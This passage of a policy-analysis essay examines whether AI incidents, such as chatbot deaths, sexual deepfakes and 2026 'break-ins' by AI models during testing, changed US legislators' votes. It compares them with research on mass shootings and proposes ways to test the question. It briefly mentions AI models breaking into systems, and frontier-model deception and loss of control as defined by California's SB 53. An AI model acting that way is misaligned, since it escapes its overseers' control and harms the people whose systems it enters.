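Cruz's plans in both 2025 and 2026 included overriding state laws. In 2025 he championed a moratorium on state regulation, and in 2026 he was negotiating a bill that could also let the government block a model's release. He may have seen stricter federal rules as a concession he had to make to override state laws, in which case the bill doesn't show that he changed his mind. He also described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats, and the break-ins involved neither.

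Preemption also makes it hard to infer from a vote how much regulation a senator wants. If one state has a strict law at 6 on the 0-to-10 scale used earlier, and another has very few rules and is at 1, a federal bill at 5 that replaced both would loosen the rules in the first state and tighten them in the second.

Suppose also that senators care only about the rules in their own state. In the strict state, senators *below* the dividing line of (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.5 vote yes. In the other state, senators *above* the dividing line of (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 vote yes.

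| Senator's ideal point | Vote if from the strict state | Vote if from the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes |

Two senators with an ideal point of 7 want equally strict rules but vote in opposite ways. If a break-in persuaded a senator from the strict state to move from 4 to 7, that senator's vote would change from yes to no. A researcher who treated a yes vote as support for regulation would wrongly conclude that the senator's support had fallen.

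Real senators also care about the rest of the country, but the problem remains. To use votes on such a bill as evidence, a researcher would need to know whether each member was voting mainly on the federal rules or on preemption. Separate votes on the two parts, like those on the oil-spill bill's preemption provisions, would help.

### Disagreement in the Senate and delay in the House

The Senate talks made little progress. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By the next day, they were disagreeing about how far it should go. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

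*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who also sponsored the GUARD Act, had pressed congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their own AI bill. Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce a bill with Casar to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The increased attention had led to more proposals, but a majority had not agreed on any text.

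The main obstacle in the House was the schedule. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and favoured "light touch" regulation. On September 13, he said Congress should "resist" imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The only AI bill he planned to bring to the floor that week was a narrow one on data centres.

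On September 16, the day before the House was due to leave for seven weeks, 107 House Democrats wrote to Johnson asking him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Trahan, one of the letter's organisers, said proposals were ready and members only needed the will to act. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead, according to Stan (2026) in *Action, not vacation*.

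The letter is weak evidence of how its signatories would vote. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), they wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI but not about whether Congress must act. A member could sign while opposing preemption, a pause or a government power to block releases. Signing also let Democrats criticise the Republican leadership shortly before an election, at little risk to themselves.

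Johnson's decision also does not show that a majority of the House opposed regulation. Some Republicans wanted Congress to act too, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who had called for a special session on AI. Others were more cautious. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish. Without a floor vote, we cannot know how many Republicans would have supported a particular bill.

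By late September, the Senate was in its last week before the elections. The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a relatively weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026).

### Cruz's objection to Warner's bill

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, which was enough to block it. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

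The objection gives almost no evidence of what the Senate thought, because Cruz could have blocked the bill whether ten senators supported it or 90 did. Only Warner and Cruz took a position on the request, and the other 98 senators did not have to.

The other senators' silence doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the bill. Once Cruz had objected to the request for unanimous consent, senators who disliked the bill had no need to object, and supporters had no way to vote for it.

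Senators sometimes count the support for a bill themselves, as Cruz did for the Take It Down Act. Such a count can suggest how broad the support is, but it comes from someone who wants the bill to pass. It also includes senators who are only willing to let the bill through, which is a weaker commitment than voting for it in a recorded vote.

Cruz's objection is also limited evidence of his own views on regulation. He was still negotiating a rival bill that included the preemption he wanted. He might have supported some safety requirements but objected to Warner's terms, or to passing the bill without debate. As chair of the Commerce Committee, he had a further reason to prefer his own negotiations.

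The day after he blocked Warner's bill, Cruz blocked one from Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Party rivalry therefore does not seem to explain his objections that week. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) links his objection to Blackburn's bill to their long-running disagreement over how to regulate AI.

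A recorded vote on Warner's bill would have been far more useful, even if the bill had failed. Researchers could have compared how members of the same party voted and, if the bill came back, checked whether the same senators changed their votes. But Thune largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor, and he was one of the three senators negotiating the rival draft.

### The November 2026 elections

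Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3 and will take over in January 2027. Some new members may vote differently on AI from the people they replace, but that would not mean the break-ins or Coxon's warning helped elect them.

There is little reason to think AI decided the election result. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. Voters had other reasons to turn against the president's party. An Associated Press–NORC poll published on October 1 found that only 17% of American adults approved of Donald Trump's handling of the cost of living. AI may still have influenced some voters or individual races, but a national swing towards Democrats is not evidence that it did.

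Replacing legislators can change votes on AI even if AI did not influence the elections. Suppose high prices lead voters to replace a Republican who opposed a duty of care with a Democrat who supports one. The seat's vote would change from no to yes, which would look like a response to the break-ins in a simple comparison of votes before and after them.

The change of leadership may matter more than the new members. Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and many of them told Solender before the elections that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said AI should be one of the party's top priorities. As of September, Jeffries had not decided whether to create a select committee on AI, although most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support.

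A new majority could therefore hold the first roll-call votes on rules for frontier models even if no returning member had changed position. The bills would probably differ too. Democratic leaders might schedule stricter bills with less preemption, and some Republicans who had been open to the Senate draft might oppose them even if they were no less worried about AI.

Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the elections, and Smith connects the fall to the new balance of power in Congress. The new majority will still need Republican support for most laws, because Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Trump has said he wants guardrails on AI, but also that too much regulation could hold back American companies competing with China.

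## Where the gun findings apply to AI bills and where they do not

The 2026 break-ins did limited damage and led to no floor vote in Congress before the elections, so they don't show how legislators would respond to something much worse. People who work on AI risk often call such an event a "warning shot", meaning an AI failure serious enough to alarm governments while there is still time to respond. Some of them expect a warning shot to bring strict regulation. Others expect people to argue about what happened and keep their existing views, and think legislators might pass laws that don't address the problem.

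The gun findings help choose between these predictions only as far as AI politics resemble gun politics. That depends on how divided the parties are, who organises against new rules, where the harm falls, how familiar harmful events have become, how clear their causes are, and whether legislators have already made up their minds.

### Two predictions about a warning shot

Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thinks only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act on AI safety, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He said the chief executive of one leading AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

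The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* makes the argument in more detail and answers the objection that COVID-19 killed millions and still led to little preparation for the next pandemic. Most people see a pandemic as a natural event, so they have no industry to blame. After the Three Mile Island accident, people could blame the nuclear industry, and regulation eventually made new nuclear plants uneconomic in the United States, even though the accident was not conclusively shown to have killed anyone. An AI company that caused a catastrophe would be an even easier target, since politicians and journalists already like to attack large technology companies.

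Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than the essay implies. Birkland pointed out that the shift towards regulating nuclear power had begun about five years before the accident, and commenters on the essay noted that a large anti-nuclear movement was ready to use the accident. Chernobyl is an even weaker precedent, at least for Congress, because Kahn found that House members were less likely than usual to take the environmental side in votes linked to it. A comparable disaster in the United States might have had a different effect.

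The sceptics include Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argues that by default people will be confused by a disaster, blame the wrong cause or come to see it as normal. In one scenario, an AI system that runs hospital machines kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Some hospitals first report a power cut and others a faulty update, while lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only on people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it.

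A reply to Elmore quotes a related objection from the writer Gwern. A warning shot, by definition, does no serious harm, so anyone who doubted the danger can dismiss it as a minor bug. People therefore have to judge whether an event was a warning, and they may conclude that it wasn't.

Laws passed after a disaster may also target the wrong things. One commenter on the more optimistic essay predicted that Congress would regulate by criteria that made sense to Congress, and might accidentally outlaw some of the most promising safety work. The essay also predicts that politicians will do many counterproductive things, and compares the likely response to the one after September 11, which included new agencies and "a war in the wrong country".

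Both predictions are about what governments would do, not how individual legislators would vote, but they rest on assumptions about the same conditions.

### How far the parties are divided

Most American voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reported that 66% of Americans wanted more and 12% wanted less. Support was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Independents usually fall between the parties on divisive issues, so their lower support suggests that views on AI do not yet follow party lines closely.

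Other polls found similar results. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support from both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers. In October, an Associated Press–NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

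However, agreement among voters is not enough to show that AI differs from guns, and surveys of officials are better evidence. Most Republicans in Dolan's survey supported five of six gun measures, yet few Republican legislators vote for gun restrictions.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials in counties, towns and cities in 2022 and again in 2023. The share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what to do about it.

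*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports the same pattern in a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. About two-thirds said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only 129 legislators took part, about 2% of those invited, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

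In Congress, the parties are further apart. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur used public statements and bills to classify 256 members' views on AI in June 2026, before the break-ins. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the other party's usual position.

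Mathur calls this method subjective. A member's general attitude to AI also does not determine their vote on a particular bill. For example, many of the Republicans who like AI voted to outlaw publishing sexual deepfakes. None of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, though most favoured light regulation.

State politics looked more cooperative. NPR Illinois (2026) reported in February that Democrats and Republicans in most states wanted to regulate AI and restrict data centres. But party already mattered there too. Jacobson and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and others that found party and ideology playing a growing role. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Parinandi describes using a list of 181 state AI bills to study how individual legislators had voted up to 2022.

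Parties in other countries are also divided over AI. Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to see how parties discuss AI's effects on work. Mainstream and radical right parties mostly wanted to promote AI. Radical left parties were the most likely to call for restrictions, greens were evenly split, and social democrats saw both threats and opportunities but leaned towards adoption.

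These speeches are a poor guide to votes on other AI issues, since a party that welcomes AI in offices may still want to protect children from chatbots. The subject also took up less than 1% of all speeches, even in 2026. Many parties have a general attitude to AI but, unlike American parties on guns, have not yet had to defend it in a long series of votes.

Judged by this condition, events could change more votes on AI than on guns, particularly in the states and on narrow bills. They could change fewer when a bill would give a government agency broad power over AI companies, because the parties already disagree about that.

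### Organised opposition

Bouton and colleagues traced much of the gun lobby's strength to people who choose candidates on gun policy alone. AI companies have money and lobbyists, but there is little sign that a similar bloc of voters would punish a legislator for regulating AI. A Republican who supports a chatbot bill probably risks fewer votes than one who supports a ban on assault weapons.

The same reasoning suggests that supporting AI regulation wins few votes. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want Congress to make AI a priority but still rank it below issues such as inflation and the economy. When few voters on either side choose candidates because of AI, donors and party leaders may have more influence.

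Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NOTUS that "AI folks" were putting "a tremendous amount of money" into the 2026 elections and that this obviously affected members of Congress. Mathur thinks fundraising helps explain why many Democrats do not want to be known as against AI. After Mathur wrote to members about their classifications, a dozen fewer Democrats ended up in the "critical" group because their staff insisted their views were more nuanced.

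Fear of AI donors could explain that reaction, but so could a sincere belief that AI has both benefits and risks. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so even detailed spending records would not show that money had changed votes.

Supporters of regulation are also organised, and they come from both parties. According to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, an open letter calling for sweeping AI safeguards brought together the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck with Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, an adviser to Barack Obama. A Republican who wants to vote for regulation can therefore point to well-known conservatives who agree.

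The White House has been a more direct obstacle for Republicans. In early 2026 it tried to block a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have made AI developers disclose their safety and child-protection plans. Axios reported that the administration called it "unfixable". But pressure from a president can change more quickly than the views of a large group of voters. Donald Trump has generally opposed strict regulation, yet in 2026 he signed an executive order that added some oversight of AI companies.

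The opponents also vary from bill to bill. Jacobson and colleagues compared two AI laws in Colorado. In 2021, insurance associations and business groups testified against a bill on the use of AI to set insurance prices, or asked for major changes to it. Civil rights and consumer groups testified in favour, no academics appeared, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported limits on facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed them. Some Republicans voted for that bill, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

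Those Republicans had probably not changed their minds about AI regulation, since the two bills covered different subjects and had different opponents. Two laws are too few to separate the witnesses' influence from the subject's.

Opposition to AI rules is therefore less consistent than opposition to gun control. An event is much more likely to change votes when a rule costs companies little, as with rules on sexual deepfakes, than when the rule threatens their main products.

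### Where the harm falls

A mass shooting happens in one district, whose legislator may know the victims' families. Some AI harms also have local victims, such as Adam Raine and the schoolgirls in the deepfake cases. But the products are available everywhere, and the companies affected by the break-ins were not all in one district. Most legislators will therefore hear about an AI harm from the news rather than from their own constituents.

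AI events are probably less able to change votes, because members of Congress responded mainly to disasters and import shocks that hit their own states or districts.

State legislators do pay attention to national politics, however. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that they respond to both local constituents and national politicians when choosing which issues to work on, and particularly to politically active party supporters in their own state. If most legislators learn about an AI incident from national politicians and party activists, they may learn their party's view of it at the same time.

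The gun study is also less relevant when harm is spread widely, because a national AI incident would mainly shift votes among legislators everywhere, and the study's design removes shared shifts like this. The lack of a local effect after shootings is therefore weak evidence against a national effect after an AI disaster, and no evidence for one.

Future AI harms could be more local. The online essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* discusses attacks on power, water and fuel supplies. One of its examples is a 2021 attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, which caused shortages and panic buying across the Southeastern United States without physically damaging anything. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The essay concludes that disruption to everyday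 life gets more attention than technical damage, but Americans also had reason to care more about a fuel shortage at home.

An attack that left one region without water would resemble a mass shooting more closely than the 2026 break-ins did. Some legislators would have angry constituents, and researchers could compare those legislators with unaffected ones.

### New events and routine ones

Americans have seen many mass shootings, and legislators on both sides know what they will say after the next one. AI incidents are newer, so they may be more likely to make legislators reconsider their positions. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists surprise among the conditions for an effective warning, because people have little reason to change their beliefs after an event they expected.

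The clearest example of a surprise is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was not a disaster. Elmore considers it a good warning shot because it did something most people thought computers couldn't do. Within months, Elmore left a job in another field and started PauseAI US. Among the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, support for regulating AI rose from 56% in spring 2022 to 74% a year later.

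Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, and every official had heard about ChatGPT, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Still, an 18-point rise in a year is large, and it suggests that a striking demonstration can change officials' views without anyone being hurt. Focusing-event theory would not lead us to expect this, because it emphasises harm.

Public opinion moved less in 2026. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, a period that included the Grok images, the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Two polls give only a rough comparison, but we would expect a rise this small if AI news had become less surprising.

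Researchers who track AI incidents care how common each type is because this can help governments decide how to respond. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts types of incident into phases, much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. It suggests that governments only watch for rare types, but investigate those that are expanding rapidly or have become "endemic". It also warns that the media can give too much attention to viral cases that do little harm.

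A new kind of incident may therefore attract attention while it is rare, even though the case for regulation is often strongest after such incidents have become common and people have got used to them. Drones that fired tear gas at crowds in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*.

But a harm can become common without losing its political force. Sexual deepfakes had been spreading for years when Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and new scandals kept giving legislators recognisable victims to talk about. On balance, AI incidents have more potential to change votes than shootings do because AI is newer, though this difference will probably shrink as more incidents resemble earlier ones.

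### Clear causes and rules that fit them

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) argues that AI rules tend to work better when policymakers can identify the precise harm and who is best placed to prevent it. Sexual deepfakes meet this test easily, because a law can target the person who publishes the image and the website that hosts it.

The cause is harder to establish when a chatbot user dies. In early 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times, Axios reported. A legislator can accept that the chatbot behaved badly and still doubt that it caused the death, or that a particular rule would have prevented it.

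The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark expects such lawsuits to lead to rules anyway, such as a requirement to test models for specific harms before release. He admits that these rules would be narrower than the safety testing some people want, but thinks the cases could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". The chatbot bills so far fit this modest version of the warning-shot prediction better than they fit predictions of sweeping regulation.

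People disputed both the cause of the break-ins and the remedy. The break-ins happened during tests, so a law that only controlled the release of finished models might not have stopped them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the year's AI breaches prompted calls for better testing and reporting. One popular proposal is to license independent organisations to check AI systems.

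That proposal existed before the first disclosures in July. Ohio legislators introduced a bill on such organisations in December 2025, and Virginia and Connecticut passed measures in the spring of 2026. California passed a law in September that lets organisations seek official recognition but does not require any AI company to use one. Illinois went further and required the largest developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

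Kalkar and colleagues support independent checks but think these measures focus too much on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They argue that the danger often depends on how an organisation uses a model. The same model might draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside evaluation. If they are right, legislators are responding to new incidents with an existing remedy without first working out which harms it would prevent.

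Even when the cause of a harm is clear, the response is not always to restrict it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that an AI-assisted cyberattack might mainly increase demand for AI defences, and that governments would want AI's help with a pandemic even if AI had helped to cause it. Some Florida Republicans responded to the Parkland shooting in much the same way, by letting more teachers carry guns.

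Describing a problem precisely can also lose votes. In 2019, an Idaho Republican proposed requiring software used to assess criminal defendants before trial to be free from bias. Opponents disputed that the bias existed, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. The sponsor dropped the requirement and focused on opening the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a vague description of the problem can help both parties agree, though it may make the resulting law less effective.

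Describing a problem precisely enough to write an effective law can also reveal what legislators disagree about, as Birkland suspected. Most AI events have disputed causes, so they are less likely to change votes than their novelty alone would suggest. Sexual deepfakes are the main exception.

### Legislators without settled views

Many state legislators had voted on guns for years before a shooting in their district. Few have a comparable record on AI. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials and found that 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed.

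The best experiment on how legislators respond to stories about AI took place in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the US and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank.

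The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Engagement was 30% higher among legislators who received a story than in the control group, and those who received expert information engaged about as much as those who received a story. Stories about social harms drew as much engagement as stories about the economy, regardless of party. Legislators from states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage.

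Because chance decided which email each legislator received, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of votes after real events. But it concerns only legislators' attention, and they risk almost nothing by clicking on a link, whereas they can lose a donor or a seat over a vote. Stories about victims also did no better than a fact sheet.

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can also reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. So a story that interests a legislator in AI may not make them more willing to regulate it.

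The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released. Views in Congress have since become firmer, at least among Republicans. The only Republican office that asked Mathur to change its classification did so to stress that the member was very positive about AI.

Events can influence votes more when legislators' views are unsettled. But a legislator who first forms an opinion after an incident has not converted, because they had no earlier position to abandon, and Chen and Kappelman's method would miss them. An AI incident could therefore have a large effect on votes without producing much conversion.

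### How the cases compare

The AI cases differ on these conditions, and their outcomes differ too.

| Event | Party division beforehand | Type of bill | Outcome | Evidence of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass shootings in legislators' districts | Deep | Gun restrictions | No average shift in votes | A few individuals |
| Chatbot deaths, California | Moderate | Duties for companion chatbots | One law in 2025; legislature passed a stricter bill in 2026 | Some, among Republicans |
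| Chatbot deaths, Congress | Slight on children's online safety | Bans, age checks or parental controls | House passed a package; no law yet | Almost none |
| Sexual deepfakes, Congress | Slight | Criminal penalties, removal rules, right to sue | One law; another bill stalled in the House | Almost none |
| Break-ins by AI models, Congress | Clear on AI in general | Safety duties, often with preemption | No floor vote before the elections | None |

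Legislators acted most decisively on sexual deepfakes, where the parties mostly agreed, the cause was clear and few companies objected. But the best evidence of conversion comes from California's chatbot bills, where most Republicans had not supported the first versions. An event can convert only legislators who start out opposed, so weak party division leaves fewer to convert, even though it makes a law easier to pass after an event.

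There are too few cases to show which condition matters most. Sexual deepfakes met nearly all the favourable conditions, while several unfavourable ones were present in the break-ins. Congress also had far less time to respond to the break-ins, so it may not have voted by November as much for lack of time as for political reasons.

### Whether repeated incidents could divide the parties

Party division over AI is weak now but may grow. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) observed that high-profile incidents had already changed AI policy in several places. They also warned that AI policy would become less flexible as people settled on ways of describing the problem and interest groups worked out what they wanted. Each incident speeds up both processes.

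Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who lobbies for and against it, and which existing policy area it becomes part of. Two Illinois proposals show how the kind of rule can matter. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed making some employers report the race of applicants and hires, although the proposal included no means of enforcement.

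Repeated incidents could turn many issues from bipartisan to partisan. After the first incident, legislators can agree to require a warning label or a published plan. If the harm continues, supporters of regulation will say that the mild rule failed and ask for audits, liability or a power to block products. Democrats and Republicans already disagree about those kinds of rules.

The parties also have electoral reasons to take different positions on AI regulation. In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. This gives Democrats a reason to campaign on each new incident. Republicans could respond by supporting regulation, which would remove the advantage, or by arguing that Democrats would let China win.

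Some Americans are receptive to the second response. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Two legislators could be equally alarmed by an incident and still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

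Some of the current division may depend on who is in power. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to promote AI, and opposition parties to stress its threats, after allowing for their ideology. American Republicans might therefore become more critical of AI under a Democratic president. The new Congress will be only a partial test of this, because Trump will still be in the White House.

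But more attention does not necessarily divide the parties. The party gap among local officials halved in the year after ChatGPT's release, when AI was constantly in the news. Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act after more than a year of publicity about chatbot deaths.

The kind of incident probably matters more than the number of incidents. Either party would find it hard to dismiss further harms to children, and many of the proposed remedies are narrow. An incident that seemed to require a powerful new regulator, or that involved racial bias, would raise a subject the parties have argued about for decades. Several such incidents could make votes on AI much more like votes on guns.

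## How the question could be tested on AI votes

No published study appears to have tested whether AI incidents change legislators' votes. The closest is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 1,700 votes by state legislators on 32 AI roll calls between 2019 and 2022. On bills to protect consumers, its model predicted that 99.8% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans would vote yes. On other AI bills, which mostly concerned economic growth, the study found no clear difference between the parties.

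Their model did not include incidents, and all the votes came before ChatGPT's release. Parinandi later told the Niskanen Center that the study was "already dated". Other researchers have looked at incidents or bills without examining votes. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) considers how incidents lead to regulation, and *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analyses 319 state bills.

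Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI votes became more partisan over time and, by the last year of their data, were more partisan than the average vote. Simply comparing votes before and after an incident would mix any effect of the incident with this trend, so a test needs a comparison group, as in the gun study.

### Coding the bills

The first step is to collect the roll calls and code each bill as stricter (+1), neutral (0) or looser (−1). The votes are easy to get from LegiScan's *National Legislative Datasets*, which are openly licensed. LegiScan also supplied the gun study's votes for every state except California. There are also plenty of bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, up from 634 in 2024.

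Many of these bills would not help test the question. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) used a language model, with human checks, to classify 3,124 state AI bills. They found that 61.7% were regulatory, but one in four only set up a task force, study or report. Enacted laws are even less useful for measuring strictness. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*, only 33 of the 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 specifically regulated companies that develop or deploy AI. A researcher would therefore also need votes on failed bills, and committee votes, which Chen and Kappelman included where they could.

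Coders will sometimes disagree about a bill's direction. When Chen and Kappelman had research assistants recode a sample of gun bills, the assistants agreed with the Giffords codes 73.5% of the time and with one another 80%. Most of the mismatches involved budget bills or bills with one clause affecting guns. AI bills could be harder to code because some tighten one rule while preempting others. It would be safer to code preemption separately and to hide each bill's date and sponsors from the coders.

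### Scoring the legislators

The gun study scores legislators by comparing them in pairs, so a vote is informative only about pairs who voted differently. A chamber of 100 members contains 4,950 pairs. Of these, 2,500 vote differently in a 50–50 vote, 99 in a 99–1 vote, and none in a unanimous vote. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws therefore distinguishes one senator from the rest but shows no difference among the other 99.

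Researchers usually drop lopsided votes for this reason, as *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) did with votes in the US House. That could be a serious mistake here. If a chamber splits 60–40 on a chatbot bill and then passes it 100–0 after a child's death, the second vote is the best evidence that the death mattered. A researcher should keep such votes and also analyse the yes and no votes without turning them into scores.

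AI bills also cover many unrelated subjects. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, sort them into bills that protect individuals, safeguard the information people receive, or set up broader systems of governance. Public-sector use of AI was the largest topic in 2025, at 20% of bills, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*. A legislator could want strict limits on police facial recognition and none on chatbots, and a single score would misleadingly place that legislator in the middle.

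Advocates make this worse by attaching an AI bill to whichever existing policy area, such as education or criminal justice, gives it the best chance, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A vote on the bill may then mostly reflect the legislator's opinion of schools or policing.

Separate scores for chatbots, deepfakes and frontier models would be easier to interpret, but each would use fewer votes. Chen and Kappelman anchored gun scores to general ideology, which works because the two are closely related, but votes on AI may not follow ideology as closely. The political scientist David Primo says big technology companies have "scrambled the typical ideological alignments", in WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). Votes on identical bills in different years would be a better anchor for AI scores.

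### Deciding what counts as an incident

Chen and Kappelman could use an established definition of a mass shooting, but there is no agreed definition of an "AI incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing public databases, laws and the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Source of definition | What it covers | Can an event without actual harm count? |
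|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public database | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Yes |
| OECD | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death and other serious harms, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Generally no |
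| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Catastrophic harm, and certain thefts, losses of control and deception by frontier models | Yes, for some deception |

The choice of definition would determine which events a study includes. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the 2026 break-ins would not qualify under that part of the law. Some would probably qualify as harm or near harm under the AI Incident Database's definition.

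The databases differ in practice too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that on May 5, 2024, the AIAAIC Repository listed 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database listed 657. One AIAAIC entry covered scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, an event that does not meet the OECD's definition. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the same event can appear in several databases, or twice in one.

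A single entry in the AI Incident Database may cover one victim or thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

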